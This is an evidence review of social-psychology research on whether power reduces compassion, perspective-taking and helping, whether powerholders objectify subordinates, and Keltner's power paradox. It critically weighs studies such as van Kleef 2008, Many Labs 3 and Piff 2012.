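Powerful people might fail to help someone in distress because they do not notice the distress, because they notice it but feel little, or because they feel for the person but do nothing. Researchers have better evidence that powerful people feel less than that they notice less or help less. But most of the evidence about feeling comes from people who already felt powerful, so it does not show that power was the cause.

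Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, had 118 undergraduates tell a stranger about something from the past five years that had caused them great suffering. The researchers paired the students at random with someone of the same sex, seated them about two feet apart and recorded their heartbeats. Before the conversations, every student rated their mood and filled in a questionnaire on their sense of power, with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want". Each student spoke for about five minutes while the other listened and could ask questions, with a coin flip deciding who went first. About 30 per cent of the stories concerned death or terminal illness, and 20 per cent concerned a conflict such as a break-up. Others were about divorce, loneliness or failure at college.

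After each story, speakers rated how distressed they had felt. Listeners rated their own distress and compassion, and guessed how distressed the speaker had been. The slopes in the table show how much the listener's response changed, in standard deviations, for each one-standard-deviation rise in the speaker's distress.

| Change in the listener | Low sense of power | High sense of power |
|---|---|---|
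| Distress | 0.36 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Compassion | 0.31 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Heart-rhythm sign of self-calming | −0.22 (not significant) | 0.37 |

Listeners with a low sense of power felt about a third of a point more distress and compassion for each extra point of distress the speaker felt, on a seven-point scale. Among listeners with a high sense of power, neither feeling was reliably related to the speaker's distress. Their compassion was somewhat lower when the speaker was more upset (a slope of −0.19), but this could easily be due to chance.

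Two coders who knew nothing about the hypotheses watched the videos and rated the stories' emotional intensity. Listeners with a high sense of power had heard more intense stories, so milder stories cannot explain the difference.

"High" and "low" power are relative here. The average sense of power was 5.2 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If the researchers followed the usual practice of calculating the slopes one standard deviation above and below the average, a "low-power" listener scored about 4.3, slightly above the middle of the scale. The study therefore compares students who felt very influential with students who felt moderately influential, and includes few who felt powerless.

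The heart recordings measured how much the heartbeat speeds up and slows down with breathing. This variation tends to increase when people calm themselves, for instance when researchers ask them to control their emotions while discussing an upsetting film. In listeners with a high sense of power, it rose with the speaker's distress, which may mean that they were restraining their own reaction. If so, they had noticed the distress and begun to respond to it. Van Kleef and colleagues call this interpretation speculative, and the recordings cannot show what the listeners were trying to do.

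### Why might powerful listeners respond less?

Van Kleef and colleagues tested three explanations, the simplest of which was mood. Students with a high sense of power arrived feeling more positive and less distressed, so they may just have been harder to upset. But when the researchers adjusted for initial mood, the influence of power on listeners' responses did not shrink. It went from −0.18 to −0.20 for distress and from −0.22 to −0.25 for compassion.

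Another possibility was that powerful listeners failed to notice how upset the speaker was. The researchers compared listeners' guesses with the speakers' own ratings and found correlations of 0.24 in the less powerful half of the students and 0.22 in the more powerful half. The two halves were about equally poor at guessing. Even a correlation of 0.24 means that the guesses accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in speakers' distress.

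A more sensitive test, which used the full range of power scores, also found no significant difference in noticing. Its estimate was −0.14, in the direction of powerful listeners noticing less, with a margin of error of about 0.2. Powerful listeners could therefore have been worse at noticing by as much as they were less responsive in their feelings. The study gives no good evidence that they noticed less, but it can't rule this out.

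The researchers favoured the third explanation, that powerful listeners were less motivated to connect with the speaker. These listeners said they were less interested in getting to know their partner or becoming friends (−0.27), and speakers felt less connected to them (−0.20). Listeners who wanted to connect also reported more distress and compassion. When the researchers adjusted for this wish, the link between the speaker's distress and the feelings of less powerful listeners disappeared.

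This last result is weaker than it sounds. After the adjustment, the slope for distress was −0.07 with a p-value of 0.87, which implies a margin of error of about 0.8 in either direction. The original slope of 0.36 lies well within that range, so the link may not have disappeared. The students also answered the questions about friendship after the conversations, so feeling compassion for a stranger may have produced the motivation to befriend them, rather than the other way around. The third explanation is plausible and has more support than the other two, but the study does not establish it.

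### Feeling powerful is not the same as having power

Van Kleef and colleagues measured power instead of assigning it, so something that accompanies feeling powerful may explain the results. They suggest that people who feel influential may already have all the friends they need, or may not want a sad story to spoil their good mood. An anxious student might also both feel uninfluential and be easily upset by other people's troubles, without either causing the other.

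The listeners also had no control over the speakers. They were all students who had just met, and neither person in a pair could affect the other's marks or pay. Nobody gave orders, so the study does not test Kipnis's theory. The results describe how people who generally feel influential respond to an equal. A manager, by contrast, may need a member of staff to finish a project, and so have a practical reason to care how that person is.

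*The Effect of Power on Empathy for Pain*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, found a similar pattern with a different kind of suffering. In two studies, participants looked at photographs of painful injections into someone's hand and then reported their sense of power. Those who felt more powerful showed less empathy. This makes it less likely that the 2008 result was a fluke, but these studies share its limitation because they did not assign power either.

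In *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, Guo and Yun (2026) randomly assigned 146 students in China to write an essay recalling either having power or lacking it. The students then rated statements such as "Right now, I feel sensitive to others' emotions". Those who recalled having power averaged 4.14 out of 7, while those who recalled lacking it averaged 5.33, a very large difference (d = 1.45).

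The effect on empathy is suspiciously large, because the same essays changed how powerful the students felt by only 0.55 standard deviations. If the essays lowered empathy by making people feel powerful, the effect on empathy should be no larger than the effect on feeling powerful, allowing for imprecise questionnaires. Something else about the essays must have contributed. For example, remembering a time when one depended on a boss or a parent may bring back the habit of watching their moods, which would raise the powerless group's scores. Guo and Yun had no neutral group that could reveal this. The students also only described their sensitivity, since the study gave them no suffering person to respond to.

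A larger experiment found no such effect. FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, describes Cummins's 2025 attempt to repeat a 2011 study of empathic concern by Woltin and colleagues. Cummins found no significant difference between 136 people in a powerful condition and 129 in a powerless one. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect, but it would almost certainly have detected one anywhere near as large as Guo and Yun's.

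### Do powerful people notice less?

The best-known experiments on noticing test perspective-taking, which means working out what someone else sees, knows or feels. Galinsky, Magee and colleagues published several of them in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006). In the first, participants primed with high or low power drew a capital E on their foreheads. If they drew it to be readable from their own point of view, it looked backwards to anyone facing them. Participants primed with high power were more likely to draw it that way, which the researchers took as a sign that they were less inclined to imagine how things look to others.

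Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the task in person and adapted it for American and British participants online. Only the American online sample showed a difference in the predicted direction. Across all the samples, the odds ratio, which would be 1 if power made no difference, was 0.85 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33). The replications do not support the original result, but they are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

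The second experiment has had a much more rigorous test. Forty-two students wrote about a time when they had power or a time when they lacked it, and later imagined a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. In this scenario, the colleague emails the friend that the place was "marvelous, just marvelous". The student knows this is sarcasm, but the friend has no way of knowing. Students in the high-power group rated how sincere the friend would think the message was at 3.74 on average, compared with 4.84 in the low-power group (d = 0.77). The high-power group had apparently made less allowance for what the friend didn't know.

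Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated this experiment with 2,969 people in a project called Many Labs 3, after asking the original researchers for advice on the procedure. The averages were 3.75 after high-power essays and 3.80 after low-power ones (d = 0.03, confidence interval −0.04 to 0.10). About one in twenty of the samples showed a significant effect, roughly what chance would produce. The effect was no larger among participants who wrote longer essays, who may have taken the exercise more seriously.

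The new high-power average almost exactly matches the original one, but the low-power average is a full point lower. The original difference therefore seems to have come from about twenty students in the low-power group who gave unusually high ratings, not from any insensitivity among those who had recalled having power.

Reading emotions is closer to noticing distress than either of these tasks is. In another of the 2006 experiments, participants primed with power were less accurate than a control group at identifying other people's emotional expressions. But Schmid Mast and colleagues concluded from several experiments that power makes people more sensitive to others. The listeners in the 2008 study were about equally accurate whatever their sense of power. Hedrih (2025), writing for the news site PsyPost, describes research in which people who ranked their own social status highly, or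 thought it had risen over their lives, were worse at reading emotions. That research was about status, not power, and these people may have differed in other ways. The evidence does not support a general claim that power makes people worse at noticing how others feel.

### Muscle twitches and pictures of pain

Some researchers have looked for the effect in brain activity, which is harder for participants to adjust to fit what they think the researchers want. When people watch someone make a movement, the parts of their own brain that control that movement become slightly more active. This is called motor resonance, and some psychologists think it helps people understand each other.

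In *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (2014), Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi tested whether power weakens motor resonance, the activity in a person's own motor system when they watch someone else move. Participants wrote about a time they had power, a time they lacked it, or a neutral topic. They then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls the hand. Each pulse makes a hand muscle twitch, and a larger twitch indicates more resonance. People who had recalled having power showed less resonance than people who had recalled lacking it.

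The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* presented this as evidence that feeling powerful impedes "the brain's empathic functioning". That claim goes well beyond the experiment, which used a hand squeezing a ball rather than a person suffering. The size of a muscle twitch is weak evidence of whether someone would feel sorry for a colleague whose mother had died.

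No direct replication appears to have been published. The nearest study, from Obhi's own laboratory, is *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram* (Farwaha and Obhi, 2019). It used the same kind of video and magnetic pulses, but compared students who had more Instagram followers than accounts they followed ("leaders") with students who had fewer ("followers"). Watching the ball increased the followers' twitches by an average of 14 per cent and reduced the leaders' by 26 per cent (d = 1.15). The researchers recruited 38 students but could use the data of only 27, mostly because the other recordings were unclear. They also did not assign popularity, and a large following on Instagram is closer to status than to power.

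In *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements*, Farmer, Carr and colleagues (2016) tested whether power affects imitation itself. Participants pressed a key with their index finger when they saw a 1 and with their middle finger when they saw a 2, while a hand on the screen moved one of its own fingers. People are usually faster when the hand makes the same movement as they do. Two of the five experiments varied power, one with a card-choosing task and the other with a writing task, and neither changed the size of this advantage. Statistical tests comparing "no effect" with "some effect" favoured no effect in all five. Reaction times may not measure the same thing as the muscle twitches in the 2014 experiment, so this isn't a replication. But if power dulled people's automatic response to others' movements, one would expect some sign of it here.

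Experiments using pictures of people in pain test compassion more directly. In *Exploring the relationship between social power and the ERP components of empathy*, Galang, Jenkins and colleagues used a double-blind version of the recall essay and recorded electrical activity in the brain. Both groups showed a stronger early response to pictures of pain, but only the high-power group also showed a stronger later response. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that power simply numbs people to others' pain.

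### Do powerful people help less?

Compassion matters to the person suffering mainly if it leads to help. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, in which researchers briefly made people feel powerful or powerless. Power had no significant overall effect on helping, giving or cooperating. For helping alone, the powerful helped more by an average of 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.42. The overall effect did not differ significantly between studies that used roles, recall essays or priming to make people feel powerful or powerless.

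The average effect is near zero, but individual results range from powerful people being about two standard deviations less helpful to nearly two more helpful. Zhu and colleagues found that much depended on whether anyone was watching. Powerful people helped more than powerless people when others could see them (0.75) and somewhat less when nobody could (−0.37), although the second difference was not quite significant. Perhaps feeling powerful makes people more concerned with their reputation, so they are generous mainly in public.

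The evidence for the public half of this pattern is weak. It consists of ten results from four works. Two of the works, a thesis and an article, list experiments with the same numbers of participants and the same proportion of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same experiments twice. Their table also contains about twenty results with a minus sign whose confidence intervals fit only the positive value. They probably reversed the signs so that a minus always meant less helping, and forgot to reverse the intervals. If the minus signs are the mistake instead, correcting them would shift the average towards powerful people helping more.

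Newer work also contradicts the idea that powerful people are generous only in public. In *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior* (2025), participants in high-power roles were more willing than those in high-status roles to help someone or prevent harm at a cost to their own reputation. In one experiment, they were also more willing than those in low-power roles. In a separate study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more money in an anonymous dictator game, where they could gain no credit. This last result is only a correlation, as was the 2008 finding that people who felt more powerful felt less compassion.

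## Do people with power see others as tools?

A manager who feels little for an employee in distress may still take a close interest in what that employee can do. Psychologists use "objectification" to mean valuing people for their usefulness, a narrower sense than philosophers give the word. Belmi and Schroeder (2020), in *Human "Resources"?*, draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's seven features of objectification, which include treating a person as property, as unable to feel pain, or as interchangeable. Research on power has concentrated on one of the seven, using a person for one's own purposes.

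The usual questionnaire contains ten statements about a particular relationship, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. One statement is "I tend to contact this person when I need something from him/her", which most people could agree with about their dentist. A high score shows that usefulness matters a lot in the relationship, but not that nothing else matters or that the respondent would treat the other person badly.

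### Preferring people who are useful

*Power and the Objectification of Social Targets* (2008), the best-known research on this question, reports six studies by Deborah Gruenfeld, Ena Inesi, Joe Magee and Adam Galinsky. The researchers expected powerholders to seek out people who could help with their current goals, regardless of those people's other qualities.

Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Objects of Power* describes research that first compared executives with MBA students. The executives had a stronger tendency to see their relationships as tools for their own success. But people who already see others this way may be more likely to become executives. PsyPost's *Entitled and exploitative people are more likely to treat others as objects* describes a survey of 372 Polish adults that linked objectification to personality rather than position.

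The executives may also have had different relationships in mind than the students did, since an executive probably knows more people through work. In seven studies with 2,712 participants, Belmi and Schroeder found that people objectify others more at work than elsewhere. Participants objectified even the same individuals more when they were pictured in a work setting, such as an office, than in a setting such as a coffee shop.

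In the other five studies, all experiments, Gruenfeld and her colleagues varied how powerful participants felt and whether they had a work, social or sexual goal. In one, participants described a working relationship and then filled in the questionnaire. Those who described someone they had power over reported more objectification than those who described an equal. Across the experiments, participants who felt powerful preferred people who could advance their goals, even if they weren't very nice.

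Who counts as useful depends on the goal. An employer who needs the accounts finished will favour a good accountant, whereas one who is thinking about sex may favour an attractive applicant who is bad at accounting. Both employers objectify the applicants in the researchers' sense, although only the second is obviously doing something wrong.

### Employees objectify their bosses too

In *Low power individuals in social power research* (2018), Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues repeated the questionnaire experiment and added a third group, who described someone with power over them. They used three online samples, of about 450, 450 and 259 people, and registered their predictions for the second sample before collecting its data. The average objectification scores, out of 7, were as follows.

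| Person described | First sample | Second sample | Third sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.54 | 4.43 | 4.49 |
| Equal | 3.93 | 3.81 | 3.86 |
| Boss | 4.43 | 4.55 | 4.47 |

The original finding replicated. In every sample, people who described a subordinate scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than people who described an equal. But people who described a boss scored about as high as those who described a subordinate, and the small differences between these two groups were not significant.

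Feeling powerful cannot explain this pattern, because the people who described a boss felt the least powerful. Schaerer and colleagues suggest that people enter unequal relationships mainly for what they can get out of them. A supervisor wants a project finished and a subordinate wants a salary, so each sees the other as a means to an end.

The experiment also doesn't show that power changes anyone, because it randomized only which relationship each participant described. A woman whom power hasn't changed might still score high when she thinks about her deputy or her director and low when she thinks about the colleague she has lunch with, because the relationships differ. Participants asked to choose an equal may also have picked someone they liked. A better test would measure how two colleagues see each other before and after one becomes the other's boss.

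Powerholders may be aware that others find them useful. *Objects of desire* describes experiments in which participants with high power who had received a favour were more likely than others to believe that people objectified them for attributes related to their power. Judging by the scores above, many real bosses would be right to believe this.

### Traits that people share with pets

Seeing someone as less than fully human is more serious than seeing them as useful. Gwinn, Judd and Park (2013), in *Less power = less human?*, tested whether power makes people see others as less human in two experiments with about 300 psychology students. University of Colorado Boulder's *More power leads to more dehumanization, says CU-Boulder study* describes the procedure. In the first experiment, pairs of students acted as manager and assistant in a mock hiring task. The assistant listed the strengths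 and weaknesses in each applicant's CV, and the manager used the list to decide whom to hire. In the second, one student proposed how to split a pot of money, and the other could accept the split or refuse it and leave them both with nothing. The researchers assigned the roles at random.

The students then rated each other on 40 traits. Some, such as ambitious, imaginative and insecure, are more distinctive of humans. Others, such as passive, timid and friendly, could also describe a pet. Students in the more powerful roles attributed fewer distinctively human traits to their partners than their partners attributed to them.

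Gwinn cautioned that, without a neutral group, the researchers could not tell whether the managers had seen their assistants as less human or the assistants had seen their managers as more human. The roles also gave the students different behaviour to observe. Making the final hiring decision gives someone a chance to look ambitious that compiling a list does not. The gap could therefore have appeared even if everyone had described their partner accurately. Kipnis's supervisors, by contrast, had judged identical output.

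"Dehumanisation" is also a strong word for these ratings. A student who calls a partner friendly and passive, rather than ambitious and insecure, hasn't denied that the partner is a person. In a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, Johnson (2023) asked people directly how human they considered various social groups. Power made no difference to their answers in two studies. This counts against the idea that powerful people see others in general as less human, but it doesn't contradict Gwinn and colleagues, because participants rated whole groups rather than people under their command.

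### Can bosses afford not to notice?

A boss who cares only about what employees can do may learn very little else about them. The psychologist Susan Fiske argued in 1993 that powerholders tend to stereotype their subordinates. Overbeck and Park (2001) summarise her three reasons in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*. A boss usually has many employees, so the boss can give each of them less attention than they can give their one boss. Employees depend on the boss for pay and assignments, but the boss does not depend on them in the same way. Finally, people with dominant personalities may be more likely both to seek power and to stereotype others, which, unlike the first two reasons, would not be an effect of power.

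Brauer and Bourhis explain that Fiske later developed the theory with Dépret. Fiske and Dépret assumed that everyone has a basic need for control. Powerholders already have control, so they don't need to look closely at other people. If they want to keep it, they may look for information that fits a stereotype, because this helps them justify their position. People without power usually study information that doesn't fit the stereotype, because it tells them more about the person they depend on.

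In 2000, Goodwin and colleagues tested Fiske's theory by giving some participants 30 per cent of the say in which high-school students to hire as interns, and others no say. Two of the applicants' files contained information that fitted stereotypes of Hispanic people. Participants with a say spent relatively more time reading the information that fitted the stereotype. Overbeck and Park object that reading time is an ambiguous measure, because people don't necessarily remember or believe what they spend longer reading.

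The kind of power may also matter. In 2009, Lammers, Stoker and Stapel reported that power over others (social power) and freedom from others' influence (personal power) had opposite effects on stereotyping. FORRT's *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* lists one replication, by Mayiwar and Lai in 2019, which partly reproduced this result. In a published reply, *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers attributed the replication's weaker effects to an unreliable measure of stereotyping.

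### Professors who remembered their students

Overbeck and Park doubted that bosses generally ignore their staff, since a boss who did would often fail at the job. They tested how well powerholders can tell subordinates apart. In their first experiment, 82 undergraduates played professors or students and exchanged emails for more than an hour. The students made requests, and the professors decided whether to grant them. Participants believed they were writing to four other participants, but a computer sent them messages that the researchers had written in advance.

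Each of the twelve messages contained one fact relevant to the request and one that was not. A sender called Jim, for example, had left an assignment until the last minute and had once played on the amateur golf circuit. Participants in both roles received the same facts. Afterwards they wrote down everything they could remember, then matched each fact to the person who had mentioned it.

Participants were used to being students, so they may simply have found it more interesting to play a professor. In the second experiment, 84 undergraduates therefore played judges and attorneys. The attorneys also had to summarise each judge's reply and say what they would do next, which made them think about the reply more carefully.

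In the third experiment, with 86 undergraduates, the judges also had to respond to memos about running the court, such as how to cover a retiring colleague's cases. The attorneys only had to read and summarise the decisions. The table shows the results for relevant facts.

| Experiment | Recalled by the more powerful | Recalled by the less powerful | Matched by the more powerful | Matched by the less powerful |
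|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors and students | 5.8 of 12 | 1.6 of 12 | 8.5 of 12 | 4.7 of 12 |
| Judges and attorneys | 5.3 of 12 | 2.6 of 12 | 8.3 of 12 | 6.3 of 12 |
| Judges and attorneys, with memos | 4.7 of 6 | 3.6 of 6 | 5.1 of 6 | 5.1 of 6 |

Powerful participants had a large advantage in the first two experiments. Guessing would produce about 3 correct matches out of 12, and the students in the first experiment did only slightly better. The professors and judges were also better at recognising which sender was irresponsible, rigid, competent or unintelligent.

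These results don't directly refute Fiske, because the senders didn't belong to any group that participants might have stereotyped. There was also no neutral group, so the professors may have been unusually attentive, or the students may have lost interest once they had their answer. The attorneys, who had to plan their next step, did better than the students, which suggests that part of the original gap came from the task rather than a lack of power.

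In the third experiment, the judges still remembered more relevant facts, but they were no better than the attorneys at matching those facts to people. Overbeck and Park concluded that powerholders with duties to an organisation keep track of what has happened but may lose track of who did it. Being busy was not enough to produce this effect. In a further study, they had participants rehearse digits, a task unrelated to running the court, and the powerful kept their advantage.

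The matching scores are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. To make time for the memos, Overbeck and Park had cut the senders from four to three and the emails from twelve to six. The judges matched 86 per cent of relevant facts correctly, up from 70 per cent in the second experiment. The attorneys improved even more, and both groups were so close to full marks that neither could do much better than the other.

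Participants also rated how similar the senders were to each other, a measure that had no such ceiling. The attorneys could tell which pairs were more alike, but the judges could not. This supports Overbeck and Park's interpretation, though a group of judges who read the same six emails without any memos would have tested it much better.

### Attention that follows the powerholder's goals

Fiske and her critics may both be right if powerholders pay attention to whatever helps them reach their goals. A professor deciding whether to meet Jim needs to know that he left the assignment until the last minute, but not that he used to play golf. In the first experiment, the professors recalled about four more relevant facts than the students did, but only about one more irrelevant fact. But someone with a minority vote in choosing a few interns may have little reason to get to know each applicant.

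Overbeck and Park expect the same difference between workplaces. Managers at a manufacturer that treats its workers as interchangeable have little reason to learn about them individually, while the head of a school or law firm needs to know what each person does well.

People can therefore see others accurately while also seeing them as useful. A football coach may know every player's weaker foot, old injuries and temper only because these affect results. This also fits the 2008 experiments, which linked powerful people's preference for useful partners to having an active goal.

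However, this explanation is easy to apply after the fact, because one can say that powerholders remembered what they needed and forgot the rest. It also doesn't fit the results perfectly. The professors were better than the students at matching even irrelevant facts to people (7.1 against 5.1 out of 12), so they had learned more about the senders than their decisions required. A stronger test would set the powerholders' goals in advance and include targets from a group that people often stereotype.

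Knowing someone well doesn't guarantee treating them fairly either. Ann Hopkins brought a sex discrimination case against the accountancy firm Price Waterhouse that reached the US Supreme Court, and Fiske was among the social scientists who contributed evidence on stereotyping. Overbeck and Park point out that Hopkins's superiors had noticed what she was like. They knew how she dressed and dealt with people, and objected that she wasn't feminine enough.

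### When is it wrong to see someone as useful?

Immanuel Kant held that we should never treat people merely as a means. The word "merely" matters, because a passenger who uses a bus driver to get to work does the driver no wrong. Gruenfeld told Stanford Social Innovation Review that objectification is "what makes organizations work", because leaders can achieve little without engaging other people in their aims. A hospital appointing a surgeon should prefer a skilled candidate to one who is only pleasant. Belmi and Schroeder add that people can feel good about themselves when others seek them out for their skills.

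Seeing people as useful becomes a fault when it leads someone to ignore their other claims. A ward manager who gives the most difficult patient to the best nurse is managing well. But if the nurse's child falls ill and a colleague could cover the shift, a manager who still refuses to let her go is treating her merely as a means. The questionnaire could not distinguish this manager from a kinder one, because both could truthfully say that they contact the nurse when they need something.

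Whether the other person can refuse also matters. Gruenfeld warned that subordinates sometimes have to serve a powerful person's goals against their own interests, and may start to see themselves in terms of what they can do for others. Belmi and Schroeder found that employees who perceived more objectification at work felt less belonging and experienced more incivility, although unhappy employees may also be quicker to notice objectification.

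In experiments by Schaerer and colleagues, employees objectified their bosses as much as bosses objectified their employees. The consequences are unlikely to be equal, though, because employees have less power over their bosses. An employee who sees the boss only as a source of income can't, for example, make the boss work through the weekend.

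## Does power undo the qualities that win it?

Employees have less power than their boss, but they can complain about the boss to each other and support somebody else. In *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power*, Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) argue that this ability largely determines who gets power. Because group members can form alliances against a bully, groups tend to give power to people who advance the group's interests, and then use gossip and reputation to restrain them.

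Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, later wrote a popular book about what he calls the power paradox, in which people gain power by sharing and treating others with respect but lose these habits once they feel powerful. As Keltner (2016) put it in *The science behind why power corrupts and what can be done to mitigate it*, "the good in human nature gets us power", and power then leads to the bad.

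Either half of the paradox could be true without the other. A hospital might promote its most considerate nurses to run wards and find them just as considerate ten years later. A trading firm might promote its bullies, who then get worse. To learn what kind of people gain power, researchers have to measure people's character before they have it and see who gets it. To learn whether power changes people, they have to assign it at random or follow people as they gain it.

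### Do considerate people gain power?

Fortune (2016) illustrates how gratitude can win power with the example of Kelly, a manager who sincerely thanks Jennifer, a research specialist. Gratitude encourages people to collaborate, which improves Kelly's reputation, and power rests partly on reputation. But Kelly is already a manager, so the example is about keeping or increasing power rather than first winning it.

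Keltner's early evidence came from student groups. In 1998 he and others studied 48 members of a fraternity, who teased one another in groups of four. Peers rated the more playful and engaging teasers as more powerful. However, members who were already sure of their standing may have been playful because they felt relaxed. In a 2001 study of student residences, extraverts rose higher in both a fraternity and a sorority. Keltner and colleagues treat extraversion as a sign that someone engages with other people's interests, but it also covers energy and assertiveness, so a pushy person could score highly.

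Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) ran a much better test by following people into their careers. For *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, they contacted former students of American universities who had completed a personality questionnaire about 14 years earlier. In the first of two studies, 457 people reported their influence at work, their control over subordinates and their rank. In the second, 214 people reported much the same things, and 540 of their colleagues rated them too.

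In both studies, students who were one standard deviation more extraverted later had about a quarter of a standard deviation more power. Disagreeableness, the tendency to be quarrelsome, cold and selfish, made almost no difference (0.05 and 0.02, neither distinguishable from zero). This contradicts the belief that nice people finish last, but it counts against a strong version of Keltner's claim too. If groups reliably gave power to considerate people, the agreeable students should have ended up with more of it.

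The second study also measured how people behaved at work. The table shows how four kinds of behaviour correlated with power and with personality scores taken years earlier.

| Behaviour at work | Power | Earlier extraversion | Earlier disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Building useful alliances | 0.49 | 0.37 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Caring and generous | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.23 |
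| Competent | 0.45 | 0.28 | −0.11 (not significant) |

People who behaved generously tended to have more power, as Keltner would expect, but so did people who intimidated others. Disagreeable people were more intimidating and less generous, and these two tendencies roughly cancelled out in how much power they had. Because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, generosity may have helped people gain power, or power may have given them more to be generous with. Participants also chose which colleagues to nominate, so the nominees probably included few of their enemies.

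The same correlation fits poorly with the second half of the paradox, because people with more power behaved more generously. Disagreeableness was also unrelated to power when the researchers measured personality again at the end of the study. If power had made people more selfish, the powerful should have described themselves as more disagreeable, unless they didn't notice the change or didn't admit it. Anderson and colleagues nevertheless suggest that some chief executives may have become nasty because of their position, since nastiness doesn't seem to have helped them get there.

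The participants had attended elite colleges, and only about a third of those contacted for the first study replied. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not apply directly to electoral politics, although disagreeable politicians might struggle to keep their allies.

### Why power might loosen restraint

Keltner's explanation for the second half comes from approach/inhibition theory, which he set out with Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). "Approach" means pursuing rewards, and "inhibition" means watching for threats and holding back. Power brings rewards and freedom, which encourage approach. People who lack power face more threats, punishment and constraint, which encourage inhibition. Ten of the theory's twelve predictions come in pairs:

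| | More power | Less power |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | More positive | More negative |
| Attention | More sensitive to rewards | More sensitive to threats and punishment |
| Relationships | Sees others as a means to one's own ends | Sees oneself as a means to others' ends |
| Thinking about people | More automatic | More controlled |
| Behaviour | Pursues rewards and goals | Holds back |

The other two predictions are that power makes people's social behaviour more consistent and more often inappropriate. Most of the twelve predictions do not describe corruption. For example, a cheerful, decisive head teacher who spots opportunities quickly would fit the theory well.

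In *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) combined 1,712 results from 813 samples, with 269,534 participants, and judged the theory well supported. Power was linked more strongly to approach than to inhibition. Its links with behaviour ran mainly through people's feelings and less through how they thought.

This is good evidence that people with power feel better and act more freely, but not that they generally act worse. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) reports that the research links power to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment, but also to helping others and speaking up. Sabey compares power to caffeine because it strengthens tendencies people already have.

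If Sabey is right, the two halves of the paradox are hard to reconcile, because people who gained power through natural generosity should become more generous once they have it. For power to make them selfish, their earlier consideration must have been partly caution. Perhaps they shared and listened because they worried about what others thought, and power removed the worry. Keltner seems to mean something like this when he describes people as balancing their impulses against morality and other people's opinions. Researchers could test the idea by measuring, before anyone is promoted, whether people are considerate even when nobody would find out. If the idea is correct, those who are considerate only in public should change the most.

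Holding a powerful position may also restrain people. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined 245 samples and separated structural power, which comes from a person's position, from the sense of power. Structural power reduced inhibited behaviour by making people feel powerful, but it also directly increased inhibited behaviour. A new judge, for example, may feel more influential than before and still speak more carefully, because what they say now has greater consequences.

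### The biscuit study

Keltner's most famous evidence that power undoes the qualities that win it comes from what is now called the "Cookie Monster Study", which involved a plate of biscuits. He ran it with a colleague named Ward, and they wrote it up in a 1998 manuscript that no journal appears to have published.

As Keltner tells it, the researchers brought in three students at a time, chose one at random to be in charge, and asked the group to write policies for their university. Halfway through, someone brought in five chocolate chip biscuits. After each student took one, two were left, so one student could have a second without taking the last biscuit, which people usually avoid. The leader took that extra biscuit about two-thirds of the time.

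If power made no difference, the leader would take the extra biscuit a third of the time. Keltner reports two-thirds but does not give the number of groups, so it is unclear how strong the evidence is. With nine groups, a share at least this high would occur by chance about 4 times in 100, and with thirty it would almost never occur.

Random assignment rules out the explanation that greedy students became leaders. But the study compared leaders only with their own followers, so it can't show whether the leaders felt entitled to more or the followers felt less free to help themselves. Approach/inhibition theory predicts both, but only the first would mean that power had changed the leader for the worse. A follower might also have left the biscuit for the leader out of politeness.

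Keltner adds that the leaders ate with their mouths open, smacked their lips and dropped crumbs on their sweaters. The researchers coded the videotapes for this after a graduate student became convinced that the leaders were eating differently. So they appear to have tested the idea on the same recordings that suggested it, which makes it easy to mistake a chance pattern for a real one. A fairer test would use new groups and coders who didn't know who was in charge.

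### Drivers, sweets and dice

Keltner also supports the second half with research on wealth. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012), which Keltner co-wrote, reports seven studies. Observers at a junction near San Francisco rated the status of 274 cars from 1 to 5, based on make, age and appearance, and recorded which drivers cut in ahead of their turn. At a pedestrian crossing, they rated the cars of 152 drivers and recorded who failed to stop for someone waiting to cross. About 12 per cent of drivers cut in, and 35 per cent failed to stop. Each extra point of status raised the odds of cutting in by about 43 per cent and of failing to stop by about 48 per cent, though both results were only just statistically significant.

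In another study, 195 people reported their total from five rolls of a die on a computer, and higher totals improved their chances of a prize. The rolls always totaled 12, so anyone who reported more was cheating or had miscounted. People who placed themselves higher on a ladder of social class overstated their totals more, but only 31 people reported more than 12.

In the one study that randomly assigned class rank, 129 students compared themselves with people at either the bottom or the top of society. The experimenter then offered them sweets from a jar meant for children in a nearby laboratory. Students who compared themselves with the worst-off, and so felt higher in rank, took 1.17 sweets on average, compared with 0.60 for the others (d = 0.57). Because the experimenter had offered the sweets, the number taken measures greed better than dishonesty.

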